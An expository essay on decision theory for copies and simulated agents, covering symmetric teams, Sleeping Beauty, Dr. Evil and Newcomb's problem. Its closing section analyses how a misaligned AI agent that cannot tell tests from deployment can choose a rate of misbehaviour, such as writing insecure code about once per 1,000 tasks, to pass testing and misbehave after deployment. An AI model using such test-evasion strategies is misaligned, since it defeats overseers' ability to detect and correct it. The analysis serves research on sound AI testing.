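Engineers often train a team of AI agents by pooling what the agents learn into one policy that they all use. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects the team's behaviour in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. In one of their examples, two identical self-driving taxis must each choose between a group that wants to go home and a group that wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve both groups and 1 if they go to the same one. This is the coordination game with 1 added to every payoff, so the best shared policy is for each taxi to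 toss its own fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5.

This kind of analysis also works for taxis that differ physically. If each taxi is equally likely to be of any type and to start anywhere, one program can contain instructions for every type and starting place, and choosing that program is still a symmetric problem.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if no small change to the shared policy would raise the team's payoff, then no change by a single member, however large, would raise it either. The reason is the same one that makes an ex ante optimal policy pass the multiself test. If every member becomes very slightly more likely to take some action, this almost never alters more than one member's choice, so if one member could gain by switching to that action, the small shared change would have helped too. Emmons and colleagues name Piccione and Rubinstein's result as perhaps the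 closest to theirs. To improve such a team, an engineer would have to change at least two members.

The converse is false. If both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 when they do not. If each taxi flips its own fair coin to choose, the average payoff is ½, and neither can raise it by changing its policy alone. A causal copy would therefore keep this policy, although it is the worst one the taxis could share. An evidential copy would switch to always going home, or always going to work, and get a payoff of 1.

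The coin tosses in the original taxi problem are also fragile. If one taxi starts to favour home slightly, the other does best by always going to work, and the payoff rises as their policies diverge. But if two owners adjust their taxis separately and both happen to favour home, the payoff falls. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate games, the best shared policy withstands small uncoordinated changes by several members only if it doesn't randomise. They also generated team games with random payoffs, for two to five players with two to five actions each. In 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size, the best shared policy did not withstand such changes.

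Copies sometimes do better by all taking the same action than by trying to divide up the work. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and otherwise nothing. Robots with a shared policy would reach the second outcome at most about 39% of the time, by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, so they do better by all choosing a.

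### Whose payoff counts

So far the copies have earned a single payoff together. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma each has its own. Cooper and colleagues, who trace the problem to work by Steven Brams and David Lewis in the 1970s, use these numbers in a more complicated version:

| A copy's own payoff | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

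A copy that cooperates always gives up 2 and gives the other copy 3. Whether it should cooperate depends on its goals.

Suppose first that both copies want to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does, so a single number at the end of each path is enough, and the tree has only one player. If each copy cooperates with probability c, then

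U(c) = 6c² + 10c(1 − c) + 4(1 − c)² = 4 + 2c,

which is highest at c = 1. A causal copy values cooperating at 6c + 5(1 − c) = 5 + c and defecting at 5c + 4(1 − c) = 4 + c. It cooperates whatever it expects of the other, and an evidential copy, which maximises 4 + 2c directly, does too.

A shared goal can also favour one of the copies. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, for example, simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world. Suppose both copies want to maximise copy 1's payoff, and neither knows which copy it is. Then U(c) = 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + 2(1 − c)² = 2 + c, so the best policy is again to cooperate. A causal copy using generalised thirding assigns probability ½ to being copy 1. Cooperating lowers copy 1's payoff by the usual 2 if it is copy 1, and raises copy 1's payoff by 3 if it is copy 2. The expected gain is ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½, so it cooperates.

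If each copy cares only about itself, a path where one cooperates and the other defects needs a separate payoff for each copy, 0 for the cooperator and 5 for the defector. A causal copy that thinks the other will cooperate with probability c values cooperating at 3c and defecting at 5c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 3c. Defecting is always worth 2 more, so both copies defect and earn 2. An evidential copy expects the other to follow whatever policy it adopts, so it values cooperating with probability q at 2 + q. This is highest at q = 1, so both copies cooperate and earn 3.

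Someone who is about to be copied, and expects to become either copy with equal probability, would also value the policy at 2 + c and want both copies to cooperate. Yet here CDT with generalised thirding rejects the ex ante optimal policy, which never happens in a single-player tree. The slope of 2 + c is 1 because a copy loses 2 by cooperating and gains 3 when the other cooperates. A causal copy that wants copy 1 to do well counts both effects, because it may be at either node, but a selfish causal copy counts only the loss, because it does not control the other copy's action. Changing the selfish copy's beliefs about which copy it is would not make it cooperate, since defecting gives it 2 more at both nodes.

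A shared goal does not guarantee cooperation either. If the lone defector received 20 instead of 5, copies that wanted to maximise their total payoff would do best to act differently from each other, so each should cooperate with a probability of about 53%.

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2019) gives a modern version with two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively. Driving aggressively is better for a car's own passengers whatever the other car does, but both cars do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Conitzer had earlier constructed a Dutch book against EDT, but thinks its reasoning gets something right here, since the other car runs the same algorithm and will surely act the same way. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by programming every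 car to drive defensively.

Conitzer also points out that designers must decide where one agent ends and another begins. If all cars of one make pool their data and receive the same updates, they look like parts of one large system. Their owners may still expect each car to put its own passengers first, and may refuse to buy one that does not. Designers can also combine the two approaches, for example by making the cars selfish but letting them share all their data. Whether two copies belong in a single-player tree may therefore be a design decision, even if they share the same code.

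### When chance decides how many copies there are

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Anthropic decision theory* that problems like Sleeping Beauty should be approached by looking for the correct decision instead of assigning probabilities, and that this decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. In a version of Sleeping Beauty with copies, one person wakes if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a duplicate wakes as well, and neither can tell which they are. Everyone who wakes may buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The table shows how the highest price worth paying depends on the agents' attitude towards each other.

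| What the buyer cares about | CDT with GT | EDT with GDH |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain of everyone who wakes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average gain of everyone who wakes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Own gain only | 2/3 | 1/2 |

At a price of x, a policy of always buying has an expected total gain of ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), which is positive if x is below 2/3. The expected average gain leaves out the factor of 2, which lowers the limit to ½. Both goals assign one number to each course of events, so the two matched pairs, the causal thirder and the evidential double halver, agree under either goal. They disagree when each copy cares only about itself. The causal thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and pays up to 2/3, while the evidential double halver gives it ½ and pays up to ½. When Beauty was one person who woke twice, the evidential double halver also paid up to 2/3 because she counted two tickets after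 tails, but a selfish copy counts only its own.

Conitzer suggested that for designing AI systems that forget or do not share information, it may not matter which theory of self-locating belief the systems use, as long as designers combine it with the right decision theory. This holds for the first two rows of the table but not for the third, where the choice of theory changes what the agent pays and there is no shared account in which to check which answer earns more.

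### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Every calculation above assumed that a copy considers itself equally likely to be either one. Elga defended this assumption in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, he will be treated well, and otherwise he will be tortured. Dr. Evil knows that the force never sends false messages.

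Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should give a probability of ½ to being Dup and surrender to avoid the risk of torture. His principle is that if two people in the same possible world, or one person at two times in it, are in states that feel exactly alike, someone in such a state should think they are equally likely to be either one. The principle does not apply across possible worlds, so the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat is no reason to think it likely. But someone who is sure that the actual world contains many such brains, all in states that feel exactly like their own, should think they are probably one of them. Thirders and halvers both rely on the principle when they divide probability equally among the wakings on one path.

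One objection is that learning about a duplicate should not halve anyone's confidence in who they are, since Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and people normally trust their memories. Elga replies that trust in a memory depends on what else one believes. For example, you can usually trust your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes, but not if you are sure you would have forgotten being tickled. Dr. Evil knows that Dup has the same memories and that they mislead Dup about who he is. Dr. Evil therefore can't use his own memories to tell which of the two he is, though he can still trust them as a record of Dr. Evil's life.

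This supports some doubt, but not yet a probability of exactly ½. To argue for ½, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%. The researchers duplicate him whichever way the coin lands, so the probability should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al. Elga's third premise is that it should also be 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

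Al could learn this if the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and put the other in a coma. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. In the second premise, Al compares "heads and Al" with "tails and Al", and in the third, "heads and Al" with "tails and duplicate". Heads has a probability of 10% in both comparisons, so "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" must be equally likely. Together they make up the 90% probability of tails, so each has 45%. "Heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails and Al", or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al therefore has a probability of 50% of being Al.

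The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a man who trusts his memories would be 90% sure of being Al if both copies woke. On waking in the coma case, he weighs "heads and Al" at 10% × 90% and "tails and duplicate" at 90% × 10%. These are equal, so he gives heads a probability of ½. Elga finds such a result absurd, because Al would know before going to sleep that whoever woke would be far too confident of heads. But given the other two premises, the answer is 10% only for someone who already gives both identities equal probability. A defender of memory can therefore reject the third premise along with the conclusion. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) also question Elga's derivation in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*.

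Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the principle turns ignorance into a precise probability. A roulette player has good reason to give each number the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a claim about the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Al's uncertainty about his identity is more like uncertainty about the price of copper. Al can treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly ½.

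On this view, the coin in the coma case becomes uncertain too. Weatherson compares Al to someone who knows that a friend rolled a die to choose which of six horses to back. At first she gives each result of the die a probability of 1/6. When she hears that the friend won, she learns that the die showed the winning horse's number. If she knows nothing about the horses, she no longer has a precise probability for each result. In the same way, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his probability of heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

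How much the exact probability of being copy 1 matters depends on what the copies want. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it doesn't matter to a copy that cares only about itself or to one that cares about the total payoff. For a causal copy that wants copy 1 to do well, cooperating is better only if its probability of being copy 1 is below 3/5. If it were 90% sure it was copy 1, it would defect and so depart from the ex ante optimal policy.

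What Dr. Evil should do similarly depends on his goals. If he cared only about destroying the Earth, he should refuse to surrender even if he were almost certain he was Dup, because Dup's choice has no effect on the Earth. The threat works because he cares about what happens to himself, whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. Before the message arrived, he would have planned to ignore any such threat, since it could only harm a duplicate. CDT and EDT agree on whether he should surrender, because neither man's choice affects what happens to the other.

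Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it implied that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and facing torture if it surrendered. The defence force could then have made thousands that faced torture if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could have responded with millions of his own.

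## Being simulated by a predictor

An agent may be unable to tell whether its choice is real or part of a simulation that someone runs to predict it. Several authors have used this idea to reinterpret Newcomb's problem, the best-known case in which CDT and EDT disagree.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is nearly always right.

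When the agent chooses, the opaque box already holds either the million or nothing, and the choice cannot change that. Either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so CDT recommends two-boxing. EDT treats the choice as evidence of the forecast. An agent that one-boxes can expect the million and one that two-boxes only $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Nozick wrote that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that people split nearly evenly over what it was. He favoured two-boxing and pointed out that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise it.

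EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. If it is right with probability R, one-boxing has an evidential value of R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever R is above 0.5005. CDT recommends two-boxing whatever R is.

### The forecast as a second choice

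Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent in front of the two boxes. The simulation's choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box.

```
                --- One box ----> real     --- One box ----> $1,000,000
               |                  choice   --- Both -------> $1,001,000
 simulated ----|
 choice        |
                --- Both -------> real     --- One box ----> $0
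                                  choice   --- Both -------> $1,000

 (all three nodes belong to one information set)
```

As with two copies, thirders and halvers agree that the agent has a probability of ½ of being the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. An agent that wants the real one to have as much money as possible therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

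½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT now recommends one-boxing, although nothing affects the past. The simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box, and its choice causes the result in the ordinary way.

Ex ante, an agent that one-boxes with probability p at each node has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). The slope is 999,000, and dividing it by the two visits gives $499,500 again. The effects of the two choices add, so there is no p² term and the slope is the same for every p. One-boxing for certain is therefore the only policy that CDT allows.

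The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), offered this as a new solution that let him take the million without believing that the future affects the past. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made the same argument and mentioned a paper on it from about twenty years earlier that the journal *Mind* had rejected. Jessica Taylor showed more generally, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), that CDT with generalised thirding (GT) always allows the best policy for agents that act only on what they currently observe.

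### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Before the game starts, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The predictor can reach this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. After heads, it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. It is then right half the time after heads and every time after tails.

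This tree has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty's, with one choice after heads and two after tails, so the chance of being simulated is 1/4 for a halver and 1/3 for a thirder. With a million dollars at stake, CDT favours one-boxing either way, by $249,250 for a halver and about $332,667 for a thirder.

The difference between thirders and halvers does matter when the prize is smaller. Suppose the opaque box may hold $2,500 instead of $1 million. Before the game starts, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. A causal thirder one-boxes, but a causal halver two-boxes, because a 1/4 chance of causing a gain of $2,500 does not make up for a 3/4 chance of losing $1,000.

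Neal suggested in 2006 that the predictor might run an accurate simulation every time but have a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant does this a quarter of the time, the predictor also reaches 75% and the payoffs are the same as before, but the chance of being simulated is ½ under either rule.

| How the predictor reaches 75% | Belief rule | Chance of being simulated | CDT's gain from one-boxing for $2,500 |
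|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides whether to simulate | Thirding | 1/3 | $167 |
| A coin decides whether to simulate | Halving | 1/4 | −$125 |
| Always simulates, assistant errs | Either | 1/2 | $125 |

The causal halver changes its choice when only the source of the predictor's errors changes. The causal thirder one-boxes in both cases, which agrees with the ex ante calculation. The two agree at any level of accuracy. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability q and otherwise guesses, it is right with probability (1 + q)/2, and a thirder's odds of being the simulation are q to 1. With the original prize, one-boxing is better if q × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so q must be above 0.001 and the accuracy above 0.5005. EDT has the same accuracy threshold.

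Neal added that the errors must not depend on how the agent thinks. If the simulation tends to go wrong when an agent thinks of a particular argument, an agent who has just thought of it has reason to distrust the forecast.

### Dependence functions and imperfect copies

A predictor or a twin may resemble an agent without following exactly the same policy. Cooper and colleagues asked whether a causal agent can treat these imperfect copies as simulations too. They call any part of the environment whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a dependant, and describe it with a dependence function F. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the dependant takes the corresponding action with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p. The predictor with the coin fills the box with probability F(p) = ¼ + ½p.

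Their main example modifies the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each cooperate or defect. Theodora makes the choice twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. As in the ordinary game, each gets 2 if neither cooperates, and cooperating costs a twin 2 and gives the other 3. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

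F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is more indecisive than her twin, Dorothea. She cooperates with probability 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, and with probability 1/6 if Dorothea is certain to defect.

A simulation would produce the same numbers, although nobody in this story is simulating anyone. On each occasion, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then copy the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and do the opposite with probability 1/6. This would give exactly F(p). The model would then contain six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by GT Dorothea would have a probability of 1/7 of being the real one.

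If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two in her group disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This brings Dorothea 3, provided that Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p). The causal value of cooperating rather than defecting is therefore

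6/7 × 3 × F(p) × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

A policy that mixes the two actions passes CDT's test only if this is zero.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff | Does CDT allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest possible) | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest possible) | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT always allows the ex ante optimal policies in such a model. They do not prove that it allows only those policies, and here it also allows the worst one.

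The gap between these two claims can be expensive in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs three exact simulations and follows the majority. An agent that always two-boxes expects the other two simulations to two-box, so it cannot change the forecast by one-boxing in the third. If it is real, one-boxing would lose it $1,000. CDT therefore allows it to keep two-boxing and earn $1,000. CDT also allows the best policy, which two-boxes about once in 6,000 choices and earns slightly more than $1 million. Because one two-boxing simulation does not change the majority, this policy is worth about 8 cents more than always one-boxing. Neal similarly finds that randomising can be best against a predictor that runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

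### What simulations can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues show exactly which dependence functions a fixed number of simulations can reproduce. For each of the dependant's actions, one must be able to write its probability as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. Theodora's function seems to fail because of the −(4/3)p³, but with d = 1 − p it becomes

F = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²d + (1/2)pd² + (1/6)d³.

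Each term corresponds to one possible result of the three simulations. For example, p²d is the term for two cooperations and one defection, which can occur in three orders, so its coefficient is 3 × 5/6.

When there are only two actions, the condition is easier to check. The function must be a polynomial and, unless it is constant, must not equal 0 or 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The function 4p(1 − p) breaks this rule because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. It describes a dependant that is certain to act when the agent tosses a fair coin and certain not to act when the agent's choice is fixed. This dependant would have to do nothing whenever all its simulations defect. But simulations that toss fair coins will sometimes all defect, so it could not be certain to act when the agent tosses a fair coin.

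Simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function, even one that no finite number of simulations reproduces exactly. The dependant runs many simulations, counts how often each action occurs, and applies its function to those frequencies. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies of the approximate problems approach best policies of the real one. Other policies can also be limits of policies that CDT allows, if the approximating functions have small wiggles in the right places, but every sequence of approximations leads to at least one of the best policies.

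Cooper and colleagues use this method in a second version of the twins' story. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions is also 0.8p + 0.1, so her probability of cooperating on each occasion is the square root of that, which is not a polynomial in p. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, which is highest if she always tries to cooperate. With enough simulations in the model, that is also the only policy that CDT allows.

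CDT needs to know only how the dependants respond to a small change in the agent's policy. The most general rule in the paper, generalised generalised thirding (GGT), uses this fact and does without explicit simulations. It applies whenever the dependence functions are differentiable. Suppose the agent shifts a small fraction ε of its policy π towards action a. The rule describes the dependant's response with a weight ρ and a behaviour τ(a), chosen so that

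F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(π)).

When the agent's policy moves towards a, the dependant's behaviour moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the speed. The agent assigns being at each of the dependant's nodes a probability proportional to ρ times the expected number of visits to that node. It assumes that if it is at such a node, choosing a makes the dependant follow τ(a). A policy passes CDT's test under these beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any action would increase the ex ante expected payoff at a positive rate. Every ex ante optimal policy therefore passes.

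One valid choice of weights for the drugged Dorothea is 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea's probability of being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if she is herself and raises it by an average of 0.6 if she is Theodora. Its causal value is therefore 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

Other weights are equally valid, and one of them gives a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/6 when the policy is to always cooperate. In the majority example, adding an idle fourth simulation to each group would reduce the 1/7 to 1/9. These changes don't affect which policies CDT allows, because they scale all the causal differences between actions by the same factor. But they make the probabilities hard to interpret as beliefs about who or where Dorothea is. The probabilities work more like weights in a calculation that gives the right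 slope.

The approach also loosens the definition of an information set. One twin's choice may be good evidence of what the other will do even if their shoes differ in colour, as with Beauty's white and black rooms. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the agent give some probability to being a dependant that sees something else.

They considered a simpler rule, in which the agent treats its whole policy as the input to the dependence function, as if the predictor could read the policy's probabilities directly. This rule can rule out the best policy. In one of their games, the best policy chooses one box more often than another, but an agent following the simpler rule would always rather switch to choosing the less favoured box with certainty.

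### Where changing the beliefs does not help

All these results require a continuous dependence function. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe, so it would gain by drinking if it is the real agent. If it is inside the demon's forecast, its choice makes no difference because the real agent will not drink, so it will drink if there is any chance that it is real.

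Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can fix this. They require the theory to assign some probability to being an exact copy that exists, to let that copy's choice affect what the copy does, and to assign no probability to situations that the agent's policy never leads to. Nozick's own version of Newcomb's problem also has a jump, because the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees any randomising, so the positive results do not cover it.

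The simulated and real choices must also use separate random draws. In another example, the agent can pay $1 to take box 1 or box 2, or take neither and pay nothing. The predictor simulates the agent once and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. With separate draws, the best policy is to flip a fair coin to choose a box, which earns 50 cents on average, and CDT allows only this policy.

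If both choices come from the same draw, any box the agent takes will be empty, so its best policy is to take neither. But a real agent that expects to take neither box thinks each has an even chance of holding $3, and would rather pay for one. CDT therefore rejects the best policy unless the agent is certain that it is the simulation. An agent that cannot randomise has the same problem. CDT also rejects always taking box 1, since the money would be in box 2, and always taking box 2, since the money would be in box 1, so no policy is left.

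### Whether a predictor has to simulate

Aaronson argued that an accurate predictor must contain a copy of the agent because the choice could depend on anything the agent knows. His example in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) is an agent who chooses according to whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even or odd number of letters. To foresee this choice, a predictor must know about the friend and every other detail that might have decided it. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about you.

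One reader of Aaronson's 2005 post replied that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. The same reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether someone knew and accepted it. It could then expect that person to one-box without simulating them, so two-boxing would be better. Another reader doubted that people can base a decision on any aspect of their experience they like.

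Neal (2026) accepts this kind of objection for moderately accurate predictors. A predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. If participants do not know what most people in their category have done, their own choice is evidence of the forecast. Neal thinks they should still two-box, because the choice and the forecast are related only through common causes, such as upbringing or education.

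Neal describes a predictor that makes the same forecast for a whole city. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people there would one-box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers both equally likely, and regards themselves as typical, should assign 80% probability to the majority choosing as they do. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

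This case poses a serious problem for applying Cooper and colleagues' method to every prediction. The box is full with probability 80% given one-boxing and 20% given two-boxing. A predictor that simulated the participant 60% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would produce the same figures. The method would therefore give the participant a 3/8 probability of being a simulation, even though nobody has run one.

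Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open why a dependant behaves as it does. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, because only behaviour or function should matter. This is plausible for a detailed simulation but much less plausible for a statistic about a city. They acknowledge that their ex ante standard is evidential. If a predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent asked at any later time would see no point in committing to one-boxing, since the commitment could not change the forecast.

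Neal still thinks simulation is the only plausible method for making nearly perfect predictions. In 2006 he put the burden of proof on anyone who believed such accuracy was possible without simulation or backward causation. He also warned that the necessary brain measurements might be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. His argument assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate simulation of a person's thinking is itself conscious. Someone who rejects this view can infer from their own experience that they are real, and then CDT again recommends two-boxing.

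### Whose money the simulation wants

One-boxing has the $499,500 advantage only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. Some agents care only about what happens to themselves and expect to get nothing if they are the simulation. For such an agent, one-boxing would lose $1,000 if it is real, and filling the box would gain it nothing if it is simulated, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Selfish twins defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason.

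Neal openly assumes that the simulated person has sympathy for the real one, or meant to give the money to charity all along. This assumption also lets him answer Nozick's friend. The friend may be part of the simulation too, or absent from it, and would advise one-boxing if they understood this. When a reader raised a related worry, Aaronson replied that the agent's goal is by assumption to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends the same argument, concedes that the argument may fail here, but suggests that designers would at least want to build such a goal into an agent.

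The sympathy required can be very slight. If the simulated agent values each dollar that the real agent receives at a fraction k of a dollar of its own, one-boxing is better whenever k × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so k only has to exceed 1/1,000. With the predictor that tosses a coin, a causal thirder is twice as likely to be real as simulated, so k must exceed 1/500. These thresholds are low only because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only $2,500, an agent facing a predictor that always simulates would have to value the real agent's money at more than 40% of its own.

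## Being simulated before deployment or by another player

The predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates an agent to decide what to put in a box. A developer can likewise simulate an agent and deploy it only if it behaves well in the simulation. If the agent cannot tell the simulation from deployment, the test and the real decision belong to one information set, as they did for the investment agent that might steal. That agent always faced exactly one test, but a tester may run several, or sometimes none.

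### Two tests, one or none

In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the tester can simulate the agent up to twice before deploying it. The tester runs the first simulation with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent immediately. If the agent behaves well in the first simulation, the tester runs a second with the same probability. If the agent misbehaves in a simulation, the game ends and it gets 0. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well.

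```
 start ---4/5---> test 1 ---good---> draw ---4/5---> test 2 ---good---> real use
   |                |                  |                |
  1/5              bad                1/5              bad
   |                |                  |                |
 real use           0               real use            0

 (in real use, good pays 1 and bad pays 10; both tests and all three
  real-use nodes belong to one information set)
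```

Let q be the probability that the agent behaves well at each node. It reaches real use without a test with probability 1/5, after one test with probability 4/5 × q × 1/5, and after two with probability (4/5 × q)². Once there, it expects q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 9q. So

U(q) = (0.2 + 0.16q + 0.64q²)(10 − 9q) = 2 − 0.2q + 4.96q² − 5.76q³.

Always misbehaving is worth 2, because the agent is not caught when the tester skips the tests. Always behaving well is worth 1. The best policy, with q at about 0.55, is worth about 2.43. An agent that follows it reaches real use in 48% of runs and misbehaves there in about 22% of all runs. An agent that could recognise the tests would misbehave in real use every time and earn 10.

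Always misbehaving is also a (CDT, GT) equilibrium. Suppose an agent with this policy considers behaving well once. This helps only if the agent is in the first test and no second test follows, so the average gain is 4/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1.6. If the agent is in real use, it gives up 9, so the average loss is 1/5 × 9 = 1.8. A causal agent therefore has no reason to change, though an evidential double halver would switch to the best policy.

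If the tester always ran both simulations, the tree would be the same as the road with three exits described earlier. The agent would behave well with probability 20/27 at each decision and misbehave in real use in only 14% of runs. Tewolde and colleagues also consider testers who use several kinds of test, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous car. Each kind has its own information set, and an agent may behave perfectly in one kind in the hope of reaching real use and misbehaving in another.

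### Screening and disciplining

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes two benefits of hiding from an agent whether its task is real. The screening effect is that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with the tester's, sometimes reveals its misalignment in a test. The disciplining effect is that a misaligned agent behaves well some of the time even in real use, because it can't rule out that it is being tested.

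The balance between the two effects depends on how much the agent dislikes behaving well. Suppose the tester runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it passes them all. The agent gets b for misbehaving in real use, g for behaving well there, and 0 if it never gets there. It maximises

q^N × (gq + b(1 − q)),

and the best q is N/(N + 1) × b/(b − g), or 1 if that is more than 1. The table shows the results when b is 10.

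| Value of behaving well in real use (g) | Behaves well, 9 tests | Passes all 9 | Behaves well, 100 tests | Passes all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 90% | 39% | 99% | 37% |
| −1 | 82% | 16% | 90% | 0.003% |

When g is 1, as in Tewolde and colleagues' example, nine tests are enough to make the agent behave well every time. The tester never learns that the agent is misaligned, but suffers no harm. When g is −1, the agent would rather not be deployed than behave well in deployment, so it misbehaves at least one time in eleven, and a long series of tests will almost certainly catch it. Chen and colleagues concentrate on this case and prove that every extra test improves screening, although it also makes the agent more careful.

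In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examine the middle case, where g is 0. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it wants to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on a fixed 1% of tasks, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant can choose its rate, and its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of a clean record and, if it gets one, will write insecure code about ten times in real use. After a clean record, the company should still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

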